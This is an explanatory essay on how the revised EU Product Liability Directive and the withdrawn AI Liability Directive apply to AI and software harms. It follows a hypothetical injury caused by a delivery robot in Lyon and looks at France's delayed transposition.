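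Under the Covid-19 vaccine contracts, victims could sue the makers, but the EU might bear the cost because it had agreed to cover the makers against claims. La Libre Belgique's *Des accords exonérant les firmes de leurs responsabilités pas si vite* (2021) quoted the view that these agreements did not reduce the makers' liability, because they could not contradict a directive. An official reply to a question in the Assemblée nationale likewise treated product liability as applicable whatever the contracts provided, except where the maker could not have known of the defect. In that case, only a scheme outside product liability could help the victim, such as the French public medical scheme that compensates people injured by Covid-19 vaccines.

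Publicly funded compensation, as used for vaccine injuries, does not transfer easily to AI. Governments urged people to be vaccinated, partly to protect others, so it seems fair that the public should pay for the rare injuries. Nobody asked the pedestrian in Lyon to accept a risk for the common good, and the robot was on the pavement because a shop wanted to cut its delivery costs.

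## What did the revised Product Liability Directive change, and what would the AI Liability Directive have added?

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two directives. The first, a revision of the 1985 rules on defective products, became law as the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). The second, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but the Commission has since withdrawn it. The pedestrian in Lyon gains a good deal from the revision and loses almost nothing through the withdrawal, while someone whom software harms without physical injury gains much less and loses more.

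The revised rules cover products that come onto the market from 9 December 2026. The directive as first printed applied "after 9 December", the date Cleary Gottlieb and many others give, while the 1985 Directive still covered only products marketed before that day. Neither directive would have covered a robot first sold on 9 December. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this in May by changing the date to 8 December. What follows assumes that the robot came onto the market in January 2027 and, for the moment, that French law matches the directive.

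### Software, updates and learning

The revised directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device, is accessed through the cloud or is supplied by subscription. The pedestrian therefore no longer has to argue over *Krone*. She can claim that the software itself is defective and sue its developer as a manufacturer, alongside the maker of the robot. Free and open-source software is exempt if it is supplied outside any commercial activity, but a robot maker that builds such software into its machine is liable for the software's defects.

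Under the revised directive, information is still not a product. The preamble, which explains the articles, excludes the content of digital files such as e-books, and even bare source code. It is unclear how this applies to a chatbot's dangerous medical advice, because the program is a product but the sentence it produces looks like information. A victim could argue that a chatbot generates the bad advice by running, whereas a newspaper only prints its columnist's mistake. The preamble slightly supports this argument by referring to damage that software causes "through its execution". The Court of Justice will probably have to decide.

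Judges assessing whether a product is defective must now consider the effect of any ability the product has to learn after it comes onto the market. The European Parliament and Council add in the preamble that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. The preamble isn't binding as the articles are, but it makes the pedestrian's argument about bad design much harder for a judge to reject.

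The change that helps her most limits the defence that the defect arose after the sale. A manufacturer loses this defence if the defect comes from software within its control, including updates, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The ability to send updates is enough to count as control. The maker can update the robot overnight, so the maker is liable for a defect in the update. The preamble also mentions machine-learning algorithms, so the maker is most likely also liable for whatever the robot learned on the streets around the shop. The case therefore no longer depends on whether the update or the learning caused the turn, which nobody can tell.

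Even a manufacturer with control over a product is not liable for harm caused by a missing security update if it supplied the update and the owner failed to install it. Someone who substantially modifies a product without the manufacturer's involvement, and then puts it back on the market or into service, legally becomes its manufacturer. Product-safety rules normally define what counts as substantial. Where they don't, a change is substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its original risk assessment, and also affects the hazard.

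The concept of substantial modification may bring some older robots under the new rules. Under the preamble, a product substantially modified by an update or continuous learning counts as newly marketed on the day of the change, and a new ten-year period for claims begins. A robot sold in 2025 and substantially modified by an update in 2027 would arguably fall under the revised directive. Ordinary corrections would not have this effect, and the manufacturer could reply that it had foreseen the learning.

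### Who pays, and for what

The revised directive lets the victim claim from more firms, which matters mainly for machines that people order directly from abroad. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If neither is in the EU, she can sue the company that stores and dispatches the goods. A distributor has one month, instead of the three that French law allows, to name a liable firm in the EU or its own supplier. The same rule applies to an online marketplace that leads an average customer to think it supplies the product itself. The shop in Lyon is not among the firms liable under the directive, so a claim against it still rests on custody.

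The revised directive removes the 500-euro threshold for property damage. If the robot also crushed the pedestrian's phone, she could claim for it however little it was worth, and for the cost of recovering private photographs unless she had a free backup. Personal injury now expressly includes medically recognised harm to psychological health. The directive does not cover the neighbouring shopkeeper's window, because it excludes property used only for professional purposes. France will have to decide whether to keep compensating for such losses on the same terms.

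Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves give rise to a claim. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of the bank JPMorgan, which leaves the customer to bear the losses from an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on someone's behalf. The directive makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand strictly liable for harm to people but not for lost money. This exclusion is large because an agent that places orders or moves funds is much more likely to lose someone's savings than to injure them.

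### What the pedestrian no longer has to prove

The claimant must still prove the damage, the defect and the causal link. The European Parliament and Council chose to give claimants access to evidence and let them rely on several rebuttable presumptions, rather than reverse the burden of proof.

Once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the manufacturer must disclose the relevant evidence it holds. It may have to compile new documents, and the judge can demand a version that a non-specialist can follow. Disclosure must be proportionate, and the judge can restrict access to trade secrets. The manufacturer can also request evidence from the claimant.

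French judges can already order a party to produce documents, but according to Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, the order must identify them specifically. The directive lets national law decide how precise a request must be. The pedestrian does not know which test reports exist, so a strict requirement could make her new right much less useful.

A manufacturer that fails to disclose faces a presumption that its product was defective. The court must also presume a defect in two other situations:

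- The product breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent this kind of harm, for example because it lacked a logging function that the law requires.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. A robot that veers into someone on a clear stretch of pavement seems fairly close to that, but the manufacturer will reply that a sharp turn, unlike an explosion, is sometimes justified.

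If the court accepts the reply, the pedestrian has a fallback well suited to machine learning. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, even after disclosure, the court must presume it once she shows that it is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works or which of its features make proof difficult.

French courts can already draw inferences from circumstantial evidence, but they can also choose not to. Chambers reports that in January 2026, in a case about vaccines and a child's brain disease, the Court of Cassation again held that serious, specific and consistent evidence does not oblige a court to accept a causal link. The directive removes that choice once its conditions are met, though judges could still easily disagree about what is "likely".

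In the Lyon case, the pedestrian would have to show that the robot hit her, what injury she suffered, and that a defect is the likely explanation. She would not have to identify the technical cause of the turn or show that the defect was present when the robot left the factory. The manufacturer could still rebut the presumption, for example with a recording of a passer-by kicking the robot and evidence that it otherwise worked perfectly.

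### What science could have discovered, and when

The revised directive keeps the development risk defence but extends the relevant period. Courts can now consider what science could have discovered at any time while the product was within the manufacturer's control, not only on the day of its release. A manufacturer that can still update its robots has good reason to follow the research, because the defence may no longer cover a 2030 accident caused by a defect that became discoverable in 2029. This comes rather close to the monitoring condition that France had to abandon after the EU Court's judgment of 2002. The drafting leaves some doubt, since the article refers to the time of release "or" the period of control, and a manufacturer will prefer the earlier date.

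Some French judges apply the defence strictly anyway. Chambers describes a September 2025 decision about the epilepsy drug Depakine, in which the Nanterre court rejected the defence because a scientific signal of the risk existed before the drug was prescribed, even though the studies were inconclusive. By that reasoning, a few unexplained reports of swerving robots might be enough to defeat the defence.

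Member states may also exclude the defence. A state that already does so can keep its rule if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026, as France would have to do for its exception on products derived from the human body. New exclusions must cover specific categories of product, serve a public interest and be proportionate, and the state must wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. The 1985 Directive allowed France to abolish the defence for all products. Under the revised Directive, France could probably exclude it for delivery robots, but "AI systems" as a whole are much less certain to count as a specific category.

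### The two tools of the AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive was meant to make fault-based claims outside contract easier to prove. It dealt with claims that national law already allowed, so it would not have created any new liability.

The AI Liability Directive's disclosure rule would have applied to AI systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk. A person who suspected that such a system had harmed them could have asked its provider or user for evidence and, if refused, asked a court to order disclosure, even before suing for damages. If a defendant disobeyed the order during a claim for damages, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached its duty of care.

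The other tool was a rebuttable presumption of a causal link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output. A victim may be able to show that a company was careless and that the output harmed her, but not that the carelessness led to the output. The court would presume this link if it was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output. For high-risk systems, a provider's or user's fault had to be a breach of certain duties under the AI Act. For other systems, the court had to find that proving the link would be excessively difficult.

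Suppose an employer uses an AI system to sort job applications, ignores the vendor's instructions for monitoring it, and rejects a qualified applicant on the system's recommendation. The applicant has suffered no injury that product liability covers. Under the AI Liability Directive, she could have asked for the system's records. Once she had proved the employer's neglect, the employer would have had to show that it had not caused the rejection. Companies, which cannot claim as injured persons under product liability, could also have used these rules.

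The proposed AI Liability Directive would not have helped the pedestrian, because neither the shop nor the manufacturer was careless. It might have helped her if the manufacturer had ignored reports of swerving. In March 2026 the EU Court confirmed that a victim may bring a fault claim alongside product liability if the fault differs from the defect. Chambers gives the examples of a producer that keeps selling a product it knows is defective, or that takes too little care over its risks. Without the AI Liability Directive, the pedestrian would have to prove such a fault and its consequences under ordinary French law.

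### Was the withdrawal a mistake?

In its February 2025 work programme, the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and said it would consider whether to make another proposal or try a different approach. Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues (2026) report in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 and that the EU has no general liability regime specific to AI.

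Critics object that this leaves 27 national regimes for fault-based claims. LeMagIT's *Devant le juge, qui est responsable des erreurs de l'IA ?* describes national judges working out case by case how designers and users of AI share liability. A company selling recruitment software throughout the EU will find it hard to predict what its mistakes could cost, and two applicants with the same complaint may get different results in different member states.

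Cannarsa seems to favour common European rules, but he may have reservations, since a heading in his 2023 chapter on European private law reads "Just a Serious Game?", in reference to the Europeanisation of contract and tort law. According to the publisher, Janssen and colleagues' book, which contains the chapter, starts from the failure of more ambitious plans such as a European civil code. The book grew out of a conference in November 2022, only weeks after the Commission's two proposals, so the chapter cannot be a response to the withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive.

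Cannarsa's opinion of the new legislation is more likely to be in his chapter with Howells or in the forthcoming handbook on AI and regulation. According to UCLy, he is editing the handbook with Letizia Coppo, André Janssen and Anne-Christine Fornage.

The AI Liability Directive would have left most differences between national laws in place, which weakens the fragmentation argument for it. It would have set only minimum rules, so states could have kept rules that favour victims more, and national law would still have defined fault and damage. A French shop would have remained strictly liable as the custodian of its robot, while a shop in a country without such a rule would have paid only if it was at fault. Someone who mainly wants a uniform market has more reason to support a common rule of strict liability, like the one Bertolini proposes for operators.

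The two proposals also overlapped. Raphaël Gellert and André Janssen discuss the frictions between them in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on European Tort Law*, another chapter in the volume by Janssen and colleagues. These include claims that fall under both texts and an unclear line between a system's user and its manufacturer. For example, a hospital that retrains a diagnostic program on its own patients' data could be either. Gellert and Janssen also have a section on the added value of two separate instruments, so they presumably thought each still had a purpose despite the frictions.

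There were other defensible reasons to stop work on the AI Liability Directive in February 2025. Much of the presumption depended on the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which did not yet apply. The EU had also just adopted the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers physical injury.

Other EU laws already help some of the remaining victims. Anti-discrimination law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once an applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination. The data-protection regulation makes a company that processes data unlawfully pay for the resulting damage unless it proves it was in no way responsible.

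An applicant still needs some initial facts. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that a rejected candidate has no right to learn from the employer whether it hired someone else, although a refusal to answer may count against the employer. Access to an AI system's records would have helped in such a case. The proposal's withdrawal probably does most harm to people and businesses that lose money through the carelessness of an AI provider or user with whom they have no contract. The proposal would not have helped JPMorgan's customers, because it did not cover contractual claims.

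### France in December 2026

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to enact the revised directive, and France will very probably be late again. A French draft existed by early 2026, when the Paris Bar examined it in its *Rapport sur le projet de transposition en droit français de la directive* (2026). Sacha Houlié, a member of the National Assembly, asked the justice minister how the government intended to proceed in *Délais de transposition de la directive européenne 2024/2853*. In June Chambers still described the rules based on the 1985 Directive as current law, and in late October ActuIA treated the transposition as pending.

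France often enacts several pieces of EU law in one bill. The documents for the latest such bill, in Vie publique's *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d'adaptation au droit de l'Union européenne*, date from 25 November 2026. According to actuEL DJ's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l'avenir incertain*, the bill has 52 articles on very different subjects, including foreign investment and the AI Act, and Parliament has still not adopted the previous bill of this kind. The actuEL DJ piece does not list product liability among the subjects. Even if the new bill includes it, Parliament can hardly pass the bill in two weeks.

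A delay would matter to the pedestrian because an individual cannot rely on a directive directly against a private company. But after the deadline, French judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. For example, in April 1998, three weeks before France finally enacted the 1985 Directive, the Court of Cassation used it to interpret the Civil Code and held that producers are liable to both buyers and third parties for defects.

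For a robot sold in January 2027, this method could achieve a good deal. The Civil Code defines a product as any movable, which judges could read to include software. They can already order disclosure and infer a defect from the circumstances. The defence that the defect arose after the robot was put into circulation is harder to set aside, because the Code grants it expressly and judges may not interpret a text against its clear meaning. They might treat an update as a new product with its own date of circulation, but they could hardly do the same for something the robot learned by itself. If the pedestrian lost on that point, she could still claim against the shop as the robot's custodian, or possibly against the French state for enacting the directive too late.
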